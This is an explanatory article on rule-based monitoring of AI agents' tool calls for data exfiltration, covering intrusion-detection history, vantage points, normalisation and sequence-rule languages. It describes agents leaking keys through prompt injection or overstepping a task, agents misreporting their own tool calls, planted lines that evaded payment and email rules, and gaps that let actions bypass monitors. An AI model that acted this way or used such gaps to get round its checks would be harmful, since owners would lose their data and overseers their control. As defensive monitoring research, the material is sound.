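# Rule-Based Monitoring of AI Agents' Command Sequences for Data Exfiltration

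## What is being detected, and what are the basic terms?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools or running commands in sequence until it finishes or gives up. People now let agents work in code repositories, mailboxes and company servers, where they can also exfiltrate private data, meaning send it to someone who has no right to it. One defence is a rule-based monitor, a program that compares the agent's actions with a list of suspicious combinations, either as they happen or afterwards. Its operators write the list in advance, and it might include reading a password file and then contacting an unfamiliar server. It is hard to say whether this works, because most of the actions involved in a leak are also routine in programming.

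Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program can no longer log in to a payment service. The agent then does the following:

1. It opens the file in which the project keeps its passwords and access keys.
2. It edits the program's login function.
3. It sends a request over the internet to a server outside the company.

None of these steps shows whether the agent stole anything. It had reason to open the file, since a misnamed key might have caused the fault, and the edit was part of the job. The request could be a test of the repair against the payment service, in which case the key leaves the machine with the developer's full approval, or it could be sending the key to a stranger. Even proof that a secret went out over the network would not show where it went or whether its owner had agreed to that.

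In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a status report to GitHub, overwrites the report with a company's confidential inventory, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks anything. A monitor that checks each command by itself has to allow both or block both.

The problem extends beyond uploads. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) observes that a payment can be dangerous because of where the agent found the payee, and a deletion can be dangerous because nobody approved it. The paper cites STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful final call. STAC's creators reported that such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

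### Terms

A *tool call* is one action the agent requests, together with its arguments, such as a command to open a file and the name of the file. The *trace* is the ordered record of a session's messages, tool calls and results. The monitors that Kekatos and colleagues study use only the trace and have no access to the model's internal reasoning.

*Exfiltration* means moving data to a place its owner has not authorised. It is difficult to detect mainly because authorisation depends on the owner's wishes, which a log of commands may not record.

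A *source* is a place where the agent reads sensitive data, and a *sink* is a place where data can leave. In the payment example, the password file is the source and the outbound request is the sink. An email or a push to a public code repository can also be a sink. A file can become a source during a session. The status report in the *Tether* example is harmless until the agent copies the inventory into it, so a list of sensitive files made before the session may be out of date by the agent's second command.

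A *sequence rule* is a fixed condition on two or more actions and their order. For example, a rule might trigger if the agent opens a password file and then contacts a server outside the approved list. Most rules for agents have been simpler. Kekatos and colleagues describe the usual ones, which block payments above a set amount, limit the agent to certain tools, or require the user's approval before any deletion. Each of these checks the pending call and, at most, a flag from earlier in the session.

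A monitor can react by alerting or by gating. An alert informs a person and leaves the agent running. *Gating* holds or blocks the action before it takes effect, so the verdict must come before the data leaves. The *Tether* system uses gating. It runs each proposed command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network request, and lets the effects through only if the policy permits them. Kekatos and colleagues instead replayed sessions that other researchers had recorded, so their rules could fire but not stop anything. They caution that a rule that fires on a harmless session would probably have interrupted it, but that nobody re-ran the session to find out whether the task would have failed.

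### How a leak begins

The person instructing the agent may be the one stealing the data. In the payment example, the "developer" could be someone with a stolen login, or a departing employee, who tells the agent to send the keys to an outside address.

Even when the user is honest, someone else may manipulate the agent through *prompt injection*. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a project's documentation. Language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so the agent may follow a planted instruction to send the keys away.

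In the remaining case, there is no attacker. An agent that cannot get the login to work might post the whole configuration file, including its keys, to a public forum when asking for help. Researchers treat overstepping a task in this way as a form of *misalignment*, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intended. Sistla and colleagues name misalignment and prompt injection as causes of exfiltration. Their threat model, the part of a security paper that sets out which opponents a defence must withstand, covers both of these and malicious users. They assume an opponent that can make the agent issue any command and has read the full policy, but cannot alter the monitor.

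The three causes look different in a trace. A malicious user's request appears in the user's messages, while a planted instruction arrives in the result of a tool call. When an agent oversteps, the trace may contain no instruction to explain it. The commands can be identical in all three cases, so a rule that checks only commands will treat them alike. One such rule can cover every cause, but it is less helpful afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to suspend an account, clean up a poisoned web page or withdraw the agent.

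### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Three figures describe how well a detector does. Take 100 sessions, invented for the purpose, of which 10 contain a real attack.

| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Suppose a detector monitors 100 sessions, 10 of which are attacks, and flags 8 of the attacks and 9 of the harmless sessions. *Recall* is the share of attacks that it flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are attacks, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. Most of a detector's alarms can therefore be false even when its recall is fairly high and its false-positive rate fairly low. If those two rates stay the same, precision falls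 as attacks become rarer.

Published figures need careful reading because researchers choose different denominators. Kekatos and colleagues call the false-positive rate the "benign firing rate". Their main detection figure for AgentDojo, a widely used set of recorded agent sessions, covers only successful attacks, in which the attacker got what the planted instruction asked for. These were 1,931 of the 6,680 sessions with a planted instruction. Sistla and colleagues compute recall over the attacks whose actions their system could trace, and count the others as out of scope. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting percentages measure different things.

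### The ancestry in intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem decades ago with human intruders instead of AI agents. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed searching a computer's audit records, the log of who did what on the machine, for abnormal use. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) cites it among the papers on IDES, an early detector that kept a statistical profile of users' habits and also looked for known attack patterns.

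Those two halves of IDES became the field's two main approaches. *Anomaly detection* models normal behaviour and flags departures from it. *Misuse detection* looks for matches to descriptions of known attacks. According to *STATL* (Eckmann, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2002), misuse detection usually raises few false alarms but finds only the attacks that somebody has described, while anomaly detection can find new attacks but raises many false alarms and is hard to train where behaviour keeps changing.

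A sequence rule for agents is a form of misuse detection, and its closest predecessor is *State Transition Analysis* (Ilgun, Kemmerer and Porras, 1995). That paper modelled a break-in as a series of changes that take a computer from a secure state to a compromised one, and its diagrams included only the events without which the attack would fail. Earlier tools had compared the audit log with the exact string of records that a known attack produces, whereas the rules Porras (1993) designed tracked how each step changed the system's state. Eckmann and colleagues explain that one such rule can also catch new variations of an attack if it treats different low-level records of the same act as one type of action and omits every step the attacker doesn't need.

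Agent monitoring uses this design almost unchanged. In the payment example, the rule includes only the read followed by the request. It omits the edit to the login function because a thief doesn't need that step. Agent monitoring also uses the idea of state. In the *Tether* example, the command text is the same for both uploads, but the state of the report file has changed.

For anomaly detection, Forrest and colleagues recorded *system calls*, which are much smaller units than a user's commands. A system call is a request a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. They mainly studied sendmail, a mail-delivery program that runs with high privileges. They sent it 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, and built a table of which calls followed which within a short window. More than 1.5 million system calls produced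 only about 1,500 entries. They then ran real attacks and counted the sequences that were not in the table.

With a window of six calls, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the sequences in each successful attack were abnormal. In a mail-forwarding loop, which is a configuration mistake rather than an attack, 1.8% were abnormal. Any threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack would also have flagged the loop.

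The method also depended on normal behaviour being stable, which Forrest and colleagues expected because a program's code is static and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent composes new commands for every task, so its normal behaviour is likely to be far more varied than sendmail's. They also said their method would probably miss an intruder who uses another person's account. An agent that leaks data is similar, since it works under a valid login and may use only ordinary commands.

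Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, studied that kind of intruder, whom they call a masquerader. They collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 UNIX users, chose 50 users as targets, and inserted stretches of the other users' commands into the targets' records. Six statistical methods learned each target's habits from the first 5,000 commands and then classified the rest in blocks of 100. The methods raised false alarms on 1.4% to 6.7% of blocks and missed 30.7% to 65.8% of the masquerader's blocks (a recall of about 34% to 69%). The method with the best recall also had the most false alarms. Four of the six were meant to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but all four exceeded it.

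The researchers considered this a worst case because their masqueraders were ordinary people doing ordinary work, and a real intruder would probably stand out more. This worst case may be the relevant one for AI agents.

In one case from the study, a masquerader in a user's account repeated three commands that the real user had typed before, but never in that sequence. The methods that tracked transitions from one command to the next raised alarms, while a method that ignored order and scored only how rare each command was did not. Over the whole experiment, however, the method that ignored order had the best trade-off of the six at false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%. Order therefore carries information, but a sequence rule still needs to be tested against a plain list of unusual actions.

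Both of these studies left out the arguments. Forrest and colleagues ignored them to test how well a simple definition of normal would work, and Schonlau and colleagues did not collect them, to protect users' privacy. A monitor for exfiltration needs the arguments, because without them opening a readme and opening a password file would produce the same entry. An agent's tool call normally includes its arguments, so a rule can check the file name and server address when the command states them.

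## What can a monitor see of an agent's actions?

Many commands do not name the files they open or the servers they contact. In the payment example, the agent might write a short script that reads the password file and tries to log in to the payment service, then run it with `python check_login.py`. That tool call contains only the names of a program and a script.

A monitor can collect evidence of the run in three places: the agent's tool-call log, the operating system, and a proxy, which is a server that passes on the machine's network traffic. This is roughly what each would hold:

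| Vantage point | Record of one run of the script |
|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The agent ran `python check_login.py`. The script printed "login failed". |
| Operating system | Python started. It opened dozens of its own library files, then the script, then the password file. It connected to a numeric internet address, sent data, received data, wrote to a log file and exited. |
| Network proxy | A request went to the payment service's login address, with the key in its body. The service returned an error. |

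The log has one line for the run, which does not mention the password file. The operating system can provide far more information, but most of it is irrelevant. Sistla and colleagues note that a complex command can issue thousands of system calls.

Sysdig, which sells monitoring at the level of the kernel (the core of the operating system), counts about seven processes for every action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. This is the vendor's own figure from early use of its product, and the article does not explain how Sysdig calculated it. A process count also leaves out detail, since the login script could open a hundred files in a single process.

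### The tool-call log

The *harness* is the program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. It usually writes the log, and many harnesses offer *hooks*, which run the operator's code before or after each call. A hook that runs before a call can block it as well as record it.

The log is the only one of the three records that contains the user's request and the text the agent read, so it is the only one that could show an approval or a planted instruction. But the log does not record what happens inside a script. If the agent wrote the script during the session, the log may contain the script's text, and a monitor could try to work out from it what the script will do. Sistla and colleagues argue that this is unreliable, because the files and servers a command touches may depend on values that exist only once the command runs.

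An agent may be able to evade or falsify the record that a monitor relies on. In Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, Joshua Waldrep, who develops an open-source proxy for agents, says that most agent-security tools are wrappers the agent has to call, so a manipulated agent can stop calling them. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, says that an agent can misreport a tool call and that its own account is not evidence. Both men are promoting products that collect evidence outside the agent. Their objection applies most to tools that the model chooses to use and summaries that it writes. It applies less to a hook in the harness, which runs regardless of what the model chooses, provided the agent cannot edit the harness's settings.

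A rule can fail even when the log is accurate, because the log includes text that outsiders wrote. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with rules that flagged payments to unknown payees and emails to unknown recipients. The rules treated a name as known if it had appeared earlier in what looked like an account or directory record. The researchers took sessions that the rules had flagged and added one line naming the attacker. With the more effective wordings, the added line stopped the rules from flagging 94% of the 403 payment sessions and 99% of the 203 email sessions.

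They then changed the rules to trust a name only if it came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rules caught as many attacks as before. The researchers claim this result only for the kind of planting they tried. An attacker who controls the directory itself could still get a name trusted.

### The operating system

A program normally has to make a system call to open a file or a network connection, whatever language it is written in. Sistla and colleagues collect these calls and their arguments with strace, a standard Linux tool for tracing a running program.

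A record of system calls shows that a program opened a file but not why. For example, a search for one word in every folder will open the password file along with everything else. The record also gives a server's numeric address rather than its name, and if the program encrypts its traffic, the data is already unreadable when it reaches the network call. A database query appears as a connection to the database server, and the record doesn't show which customer records came back. Programs can also exchange data through shared memory without the usual read and write calls. Sistla and colleagues block shared memory because they cannot yet track data exchanged that way.

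The agent has less opportunity to falsify a record kept at the kernel. Sysdig claims that a compromised agent cannot tamper with Sysdig's kernel-level record. Sistla and colleagues are more careful. They state that their design has to trust the kernel and the tracing layer, among other things, and they leave attacks on the kernel out of scope. Trusting the kernel is easier to accept when the agent has an ordinary user account than when it has administrator rights.

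### The network proxy

A proxy can record a request's full web address, headers and body, so it can search outgoing data for secrets. Pipelock, Waldrep's tool, decodes common encodings and then looks for 48 patterns of credentials and account numbers. It uses checksums to discard numbers that only look like card or bank details, and it blocks any request it cannot read.

Pattern matching of this kind suits access keys, which have a recognisable format, but a confidential inventory looks like any other spreadsheet. Encryption is another obstacle, because the proxy must end the encrypted connection itself and open a new one to the destination before it can read the body. Sistla and colleagues' system does this only for the servers they simulated in their experiments.

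Sysdig criticizes network-only tools for missing the many actions that never touch the network. This matters less for exfiltration, because the data has to leave somehow. But if a rule looks for an agent reading a password file and then contacting a server, a proxy can detect only the second step. To apply the rule, it has to find the password in the request or get a record of the file read from another monitor.

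An agent can bypass a proxy if it has another route to the internet. Pipelock's design therefore keeps the secrets in the agent's process, which has no direct network access, and sends its traffic through a proxy that holds no secrets. The proxy scans everything the agent sends. Pipelock relies on the operator to close all other routes with firewall or container settings, and the agent can avoid the scanning if any are left open.

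Amazon's Strands Shell, a command shell for agents, can use a secret without revealing it to the agent. According to its documentation from Strands Agents, the operator attaches the secret to a web address, and the shell inserts it when a command sends a request there, so the agent never holds the value. In the payment example, the agent could test the login without being able to send the key to a stranger. This protects only the secrets the operator has set up this way, and an inventory file that the agent must read for its work remains exposed.

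### The events in Strands Box

Amazon released Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, as a developer preview in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes its four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a gateway for network traffic, and a broker for outside tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. All four write to one event history, so a rule can link a file that a Python script read to a request that a shell command made.

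Sistla and colleagues set out the event names in an appendix. Suppose the agent copies the company inventory over the status report and then uploads the report, as in the *Tether* example. Box would record approximately this:

1. `shell:exec` request: the copy command starts.
2. `fs:read`: the inventory file.
3. `fs:write`: the report file.
4. `shell:exec` response: the copy command ends.
5. `shell:exec` request: the upload command starts.
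6. `fs:read`: the report file.
7. `http:request`: the host, the method and the size of the body.
8. `shell:exec` response: the upload command ends.

The upload event does not name the file sent, and no event connects the file read in step 2 with the file written in step 3. A rule has to infer both. It treats a command that read one file and wrote another as having copied the first into the second, and it treats a file read during an upload command as the file uploaded. These inferences are reasonable for simple commands, but if one command reads two files and sends only one of them, the history does not show which one was sent.

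Box's shell reports file events only for the commands it implements itself. Other permitted programs run in a separate sandbox, and the history records only the text of their commands. An operator can also create a gap by accident by granting the agent direct access to a folder in the configuration file. The operating system enforces the limits of that grant, but reads and writes inside the folder are not checked against the rules or recorded in the history. Help Net Security advises operators not to grant direct access to a file if they want a rule to cover it.

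The checkpoints are supposed to be the agent's only way out of the sandbox. Marc Brooker of Amazon acknowledges that this makes Box's security depend on more code, including complicated interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy.

### Normalisation

A rule such as "sensitive read, then external send" cannot work directly on raw records, because there are too many ways to read a file or send a message. *Normalisation* translates raw events into a small set of types.

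Calls to named tools can be translated using the tools' names. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by the ordinary verbs in their names, so that "delete" and "cancel" indicated a destructive action and "send" and "upload" an external export. One recorded session contains four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Normalisation drops the first two and leaves an approval followed by a destructive action, so a rule against unapproved deletions correctly raises no alert.

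Tool names can be misleading, though. The keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and some tools that only look things up were classified as approvals or financial actions. The researchers corrected both errors and checked the keywords against 54 tool names that they had labelled by hand, of which 47 matched exactly. Small differences in the mapping can change how a whole detector is judged. Under four versions of it, the share of harmless AgentDojo sessions that the rules flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

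A monitor can learn little from tool names when the agent does everything through a single tool called "shell". Sistla and colleagues instead work out each action's type from what the process did. When a process writes to a file, they record a write if it has read no other files, a copy if it has read one, and a combination if it has read several. If it sends data over the network after reading local files, they record an upload of every file it read.

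Under this scheme, the monitor records that the login script uploaded the password file, which is correct. If the script had also read a file of display settings, the monitor would wrongly record an upload of that file too. Sistla and colleagues accept such errors because system calls alone cannot in general show which bytes went where, and they would rather record a false flow than miss a real one. To test the translation, they generated chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the monitor's result with the correct one. These tests and simulated attacks exposed several gaps, which they fixed. For example, an early version did not follow hard links, which give a file a second name.

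System calls don't mark files as sensitive or servers as external, so a monitor needs that information from another source. The operator has to list the sensitive files. Sistla and colleagues' policy labels Amazon credential files as secret and command histories as sensitive, and it takes its approved servers from each task's description. Sysdig also considers what a credential unlocks. It treats reading a key to a test environment as noise, but reading the key that administers the live system as an incident. That distinction seems right, but a monitor can make it only if it has a record of what each key is for.

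### Attribution

A developer and an agent often work on the same laptop under the same user account, and both may run Python or upload code. *Attribution* ties each process to the agent that started it. The operating system records which process started which, so a monitor can start at the harness and trace the processes that descend from it.

For every change to a file, Sistla and colleagues record the names of the program that made the change and the program that launched that program. A policy can then let a trusted installer replace a system program while blocking the same change from an unknown script. Network rules can use the same information. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, which documents the company's OpenShell sandbox, describes rules that specify which programs may reach which servers. The identity of the program that opened a connection does not show which file the program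 sent.

A monitor cannot always follow an agent's actions through the chain of processes. A command may leave a background process running after it ends, when strace is no longer recording. Sistla and colleagues pause such processes and use the policy to decide whether to end them. A database server is harder to handle because it reads data in a process that the agent never started.

Strands Shell presents the opposite difficulty because its built-in versions of common commands run inside the host program and start no new processes, according to Strands Agents. A monitor in the operating system would therefore attribute all their activity to the host program, and only the shell could tell the commands apart. The shell has a single internal checkpoint for files, network requests and credentials, but Strands Agents warns in its *Strands Shell Security Model* that it is "a mediation layer, not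 a hardened sandbox".

### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in a trace: `timestamp`, `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient`, `source`, `approval_id`, `session_id`, `state_before`, `state_after` and `trust_domain`. The approval identifier lets a rule check that the user approved a specific payment rather than payments in general. The trust domain distinguishes text in an email from an answer returned by the company's directory. The two state fields show what an action changed.

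The researchers looked for this kind of information in AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of sessions or records in which they found it.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
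| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| State before and after | none | none | none |

All three collections also lack session identifiers and trust domains. Without timestamps, nobody can use the collections to test a rule that allows an export only within a day of the user's consent. The missing approvals have a larger effect, because a rule against unapproved exports will fire on every export in a trace that contains no approvals.

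Kekatos and colleagues say that recording the fields adds little overhead because the harness has them all when it calls a tool. That is plausible for a payment tool with a named payee but doubtful for `python check_login.py`, because the harness has no information about which files the script will open or where it will connect. Those fields would have to come from the operating system and the proxy.

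More fields would not be enough for AgentDojo, because each session has exactly one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. STAC sessions average 2.61 user messages, but only 3 of the 483 contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the agent must ask before changing anything. Its sessions average 7.08 user messages, and 52.5% of the 1,980 include clear permission before the change. However, τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

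## How is a rule about a combination of commands written?

In the example from Sistla and colleagues, the same upload command is harmless the first time and leaks a company's inventory the second time. The example is short enough to try on every kind of rule. With file names, it runs as follows:

1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com`.
2. Copy `data/servers.csv`, the inventory, over `scratch/report.txt`.
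3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com`.

The user wants the agent to read the inventory for local checks and to post status reports to GitHub, but not to send the inventory out. A good rule therefore allows steps 1 and 2 and denies step 3. We assume for now that the monitor has translated each command into a typed event, such as `copy(source, destination)` or `upload(file, host)`.

### One command

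The simplest rule tests a single event:

```
deny upload(file, host) if file is in data/
```

Under this rule, the agent may not upload anything directly from the data folder. The rule allows all three steps because both upload commands name a file in `scratch/`. Restricting uploads to approved servers doesn't help either, because the user has approved GitHub. Banning uploads of `scratch/report.txt` would stop step 3, but it would also stop step 1.

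Sistla and colleagues wrote the example's policy in two existing languages of this type. Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon, evaluates each request separately, so a rule that permits step 1 also permits step 3. NVIDIA's OpenShell also allows all three steps, because no field in its policy relates the body of a request to the inventory file.

Single-command rules are still useful. Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*, the manual for a rule language for agents, begins with a rule that blocks any email to an address outside the company. If a task never requires outside email, this rule removes that sink without the monitor having to keep a record of earlier events.

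### An ordered pair

To treat the two uploads differently, a rule has to refer to the past:

```
deny upload(file, host) if an earlier event read data/servers.csv
```

A copy counts as a read of its source. At step 1 the agent has not yet read the inventory, so the rule allows the upload. It allows step 2, which is not an upload, and denies step 3.

Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* describes the notation for pairs of events in the Guardrails language. The flow operator, `A -> B`, matches when B comes after A, with any number of steps in between. One rule in the manual matches a tool result that contains personal data, followed by an email to an outside address. A rule about three events uses the operator twice, with `A -> B` on one line and `B -> C` on the next. A second operator, `A ~> B`, matches only when B follows A directly. It is useful for pairing a tool call with its own result, but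 too unreliable for detecting leaks because any message between the two events prevents a match.

The `->` operator tests only the order of events, despite the name "dataflow". The personal-data rule does not compare the email with the data, so it fires if an agent looks up a customer's address and then emails a supplier about a delivery date.

The rule can also miss a real leak, depending on how it recognises the sensitive read. A copy command normally prints nothing, so the inventory's contents don't appear in the tool results at step 2. A rule that searches those results for confidential text would allow all three steps. To catch step 3, the rule has to match the file name in the copy command or use file events from the operating system.

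A more precise rule links the two events through a variable:

```
deny upload(x, host) if an earlier event was copy(data/servers.csv, x)
```

Both occurrences of `x` must refer to the same file. The rule denies step 3 because step 2 copied the inventory into `scratch/report.txt`, but it does not block uploads of other files.

### Windows, counts and scores

An operator may not want one read to affect the rest of a long session. A window limits how far back the rule looks:

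```
deny upload(file, host) if any of the last 20 calls read data/servers.csv
```

This rule denies step 3 because the copy was the previous call. If the agent makes 20 other calls between the copy and the upload, the rule allows the upload, even though the report still contains the inventory. A window measured in hours has the same weakness. Any window is a compromise that the operator has to tune, because a file does not become less confidential as the session goes on.

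Another kind of rule counts events. In Guardrails, `count(min=3)` matches when at least three events meet a condition, and Invariant Labs uses it to stop an agent from allocating too many virtual machines. A limit of one upload per session would deny step 3 only because it exceeds the limit, so it would also deny a second harmless report. Counting rules suit actions that become harmful when repeated many times, such as sending the same email.

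A weighted score adds up points for different kinds of events and raises an alarm at a threshold. Suppose, with invented weights, that a sensitive read scores 5, an external upload scores 3, and the threshold is 8. Step 1 brings the total to 3. Step 2 brings it to 8 and sets off the alarm, although in that step the agent only makes a local copy, which the user allows.

Raising the threshold to 11 moves the alarm to step 3, where it should be. But an agent that copies the inventory and uploads it once, without posting a harmless report first, then scores only 8 and is not detected. No threshold solves this, because an upload followed by a read has the same total as a read followed by an upload. A score can reflect order only if one of the items scored is an ordered pair of commands. Scoring may still be useful for combining several weak signs that would not justify an alarm individually.

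### A formula and a two-state machine

Temporal logic is a branch of logic with operators for the order of events, and it gives the pair rule an exact meaning. Let *r* stand for "a sensitive read occurs" and *s* for "an external send occurs". The operator **G** means "now and at every later point". "No external send after a sensitive read" is then:

> **G**(*r* → **G** ¬*s*)

In words, whenever a sensitive read occurs, no external send occurs from then on. The same rule can look backwards, with the operator **O** ("once") meaning "now or at some earlier point":

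> **G**(*s* → ¬**O** *r*)

The backward-looking formula requires that no sensitive read has occurred by the time an external send occurs. The two formulas accept the same traces, but this one is closer to what a monitor does, because when the agent requests a send, everything the formula refers to has already happened or is about to happen in that request.

Both formulas include the present moment, so they can match a single tool call that reads a secret and sends it, as the script `check_login.py` does in the payment example. If the monitor records that run as one event, a rule that requires the read to come strictly earlier will not match.

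A monitor can apply the formula without searching the log each time. It needs only a machine with two states, here called Clear and Exposed, that starts in Clear:

| Current state | Sensitive read | External send | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Allow, go to Exposed | Allow, stay in Clear | Allow, stay in Clear |
| Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed | Deny, stay in Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed |

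If one event is both a read and a send, the monitor processes the read first. The three-step trace goes through the machine like this:

| Step | Type of event | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | External send | Clear | Allow | Clear |
| 2. Copy the inventory over it | Sensitive read | Clear | Allow | Exposed |
| 3. Upload the report again | External send | Exposed | Deny | Exposed |

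The design is a small version of the state diagrams that Ilgun, Kemmerer and Porras drew in 1995 to describe break-ins. It stores only whether a sensitive read has occurred, so the computation needed to check an event doesn't grow with the length of the session.

If the monitor blocks a read, the two-state machine should stay in Clear, since the agent never received the data. Sistla and colleagues proved that a denied action likewise leaves the security state unchanged in their system. If the monitor can only raise alerts, the read goes ahead and the machine has to move to Exposed.

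The main drawback is that the machine can't return to Clear. If the agent checks the inventory in the morning, it can't post a report in the afternoon, even one that has nothing to do with the inventory. An operator could add a return to Clear when the user gives approval or a time limit expires. But the machine would still not record which files contain the inventory, so it couldn't distinguish a safe upload from a leak.

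### One clause for each copy

Amazon's Dogwood is a rule language built on this kind of logic. Unlike Cedar's rules, Dogwood's can depend on what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Amazon has open-sourced Dogwood and supports it in AgentCore Policy, a service outside the model that accepts or rejects an agent's proposed tool calls.

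Sistla and colleagues, whose own system competes with Dogwood, wrote the three-step example as Dogwood rules. Dogwood's word for "at some earlier point" is `formerly`, and it also has `since`, which their first rule uses. In plain notation, the rule is:

```
deny upload(x) if
    copy(data/servers.csv, x) occurred within the last 24 hours
    and no write(x) has occurred since
```

The rule allows step 1 and denies step 3. Its last line allows the upload again if the agent replaces the copied inventory with a new report. That is sensible as long as the new text does not come from the inventory, but the rule does not check this. The rule also stops applying after 24 hours, the longest look-back that Dogwood permits by default.

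This version assumes the agent uses separate tools for copying, writing and uploading. If the agent does everything through a general shell tool, each past event is a line of command text. Dogwood can match past text only as an exact string or with a wildcard that accepts anything, so the rule has to contain the copy command word for word and will miss a differently worded command that has the same effect.

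With Strands Box's file events, a rule about its shell's built-in commands doesn't need to match their wording, but it has to infer from file reads and writes that the inventory was copied. The rule denies a web request if the current command has read some file `x` and an earlier command both read the inventory and wrote `x`. Identifying "the current command" also requires a temporal condition that no new command has started since the read of `x`.

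All of these rules cover one copy. Sistla and colleagues also give a longer trace in which the inventory passes through a temporary file, after which the agent uploads something harmless:

- **2a.** Copy `data/servers.csv` to `scratch/tmp.csv`.
- **2b.** Copy `scratch/tmp.csv` over `scratch/report.txt`.
- **3.** Upload `scratch/report.txt`.
- **4.** Copy `templates/status.txt`, a public template, to `scratch/status.txt`.
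- **5.** Upload `scratch/status.txt`.

The correct verdicts are to deny step 3 and allow step 5. Assuming that everything happens within the look-back period and that a denied upload does not end the session, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Step 3 (inventory) | Step 5 (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| No upload from `data/` | Allows, wrongly | Allows |
| No upload after a read of the inventory (the two-state machine) | Denies | Denies, wrongly |
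| No upload of a file copied from the inventory | Allows, wrongly | Allows |
| The same, plus a clause for two copies | Denies | Allows |
| No upload of any file written after a read of the inventory | Denies | Denies, wrongly |

The one-copy rule fails at step 3 because the last copy into the report came from `scratch/tmp.csv`, and the rule mentions only `data/servers.csv`. Repairing it takes a second clause with a variable for the file in the middle:

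```
deny upload(x) if, for some file y,
    copy(data/servers.csv, y) occurred
    and copy(y, x) occurred later
```

A chain of three copies needs a third clause with two intermediate files, and each further copy needs another clause. Sistla and colleagues point out that, in this language, each condition about the past names one kind of action and a rule cannot refer to itself. The rule's author therefore has to write out every link of the chain.

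The number of patterns grows quickly when there are several ways to move data between files. With *m* such actions, a chain of *j* steps can take *m*<sup>*j*</sup> forms, so covering every chain of up to *k* steps takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*<sup>*k*</sup> patterns. For three actions, such as copying, appending and moving, and chains of up to four steps, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, none of which would match a chain of five steps.

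The last rule in the table avoids this by ignoring how the data travelled. It denies the upload of any file that the agent wrote after reading the inventory, so it covers chains of any length. It is somewhat less strict than the two-state machine, since it allows the upload of a file that the agent has not changed since reading the inventory. But it denies step 5, because the agent wrote the status file after reading the inventory, even though the contents came from a public template. The rule could block a large share of ordinary uploads for an agent that writes files all day.

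A language that allows a definition to refer to itself needs only two lines for a chain of any length:

```
x holds inventory data if copy(data/servers.csv, x) occurred
x holds inventory data if copy(y, x) occurred while y held inventory data
```

By updating these facts after each event, a monitor keeps a sensitivity label on every file. Sistla and colleagues' system uses these labels to deny step 3 and allow step 5 with a single upload rule.

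### A pair rule with an exception

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a monitor whose rule about pairs of commands has an explicit exception for workflows that are supposed to send sensitive data out. The rules are written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules, and a solver works out what follows from them.

Their worked case has two harmless tools. One reads records from a database, and the other updates projects on GitHub. ToolGuardian checks each tool before installation and approves both, because neither tool combines sensitive data with outside communication. When the agent runs them, the user's task permits the database read and also permits the project update. Only the combination breaks a rule, which in plain notation is:

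```
block workflow C if
    step I comes before step J in C
    and step I reads sensitive data
    and step J updates an external project
    and no fact permits C to transfer sensitive data outside
```

The last line is the safe-flow exception. In Answer Set Programming, "not" means that the solver cannot derive the statement, so the rule blocks the workflow unless someone has recorded a permission. The operator therefore has to list the permitted transfers rather than the forbidden ones.

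In the three-step example, suppose the inventory is on the list of sensitive data and the monitor classifies an upload to GitHub as an external project update. The rule then allows steps 1 and 2 and blocks step 3. Like the two-state machine, the rule checks only the order of the steps, so in the longer trace it would also block the harmless upload at step 5.

If the operator grants the exception, the rule allows both uploads. The exception names a workflow and a type of transfer, but not the records or the recipient. A company whose agent posts stock levels to a customer's project page would need to grant the exception, which would then also cover every other sensitive record the workflow reads. An operator could write a narrower permission in the same language, but someone would have to specify which records may go to which project.

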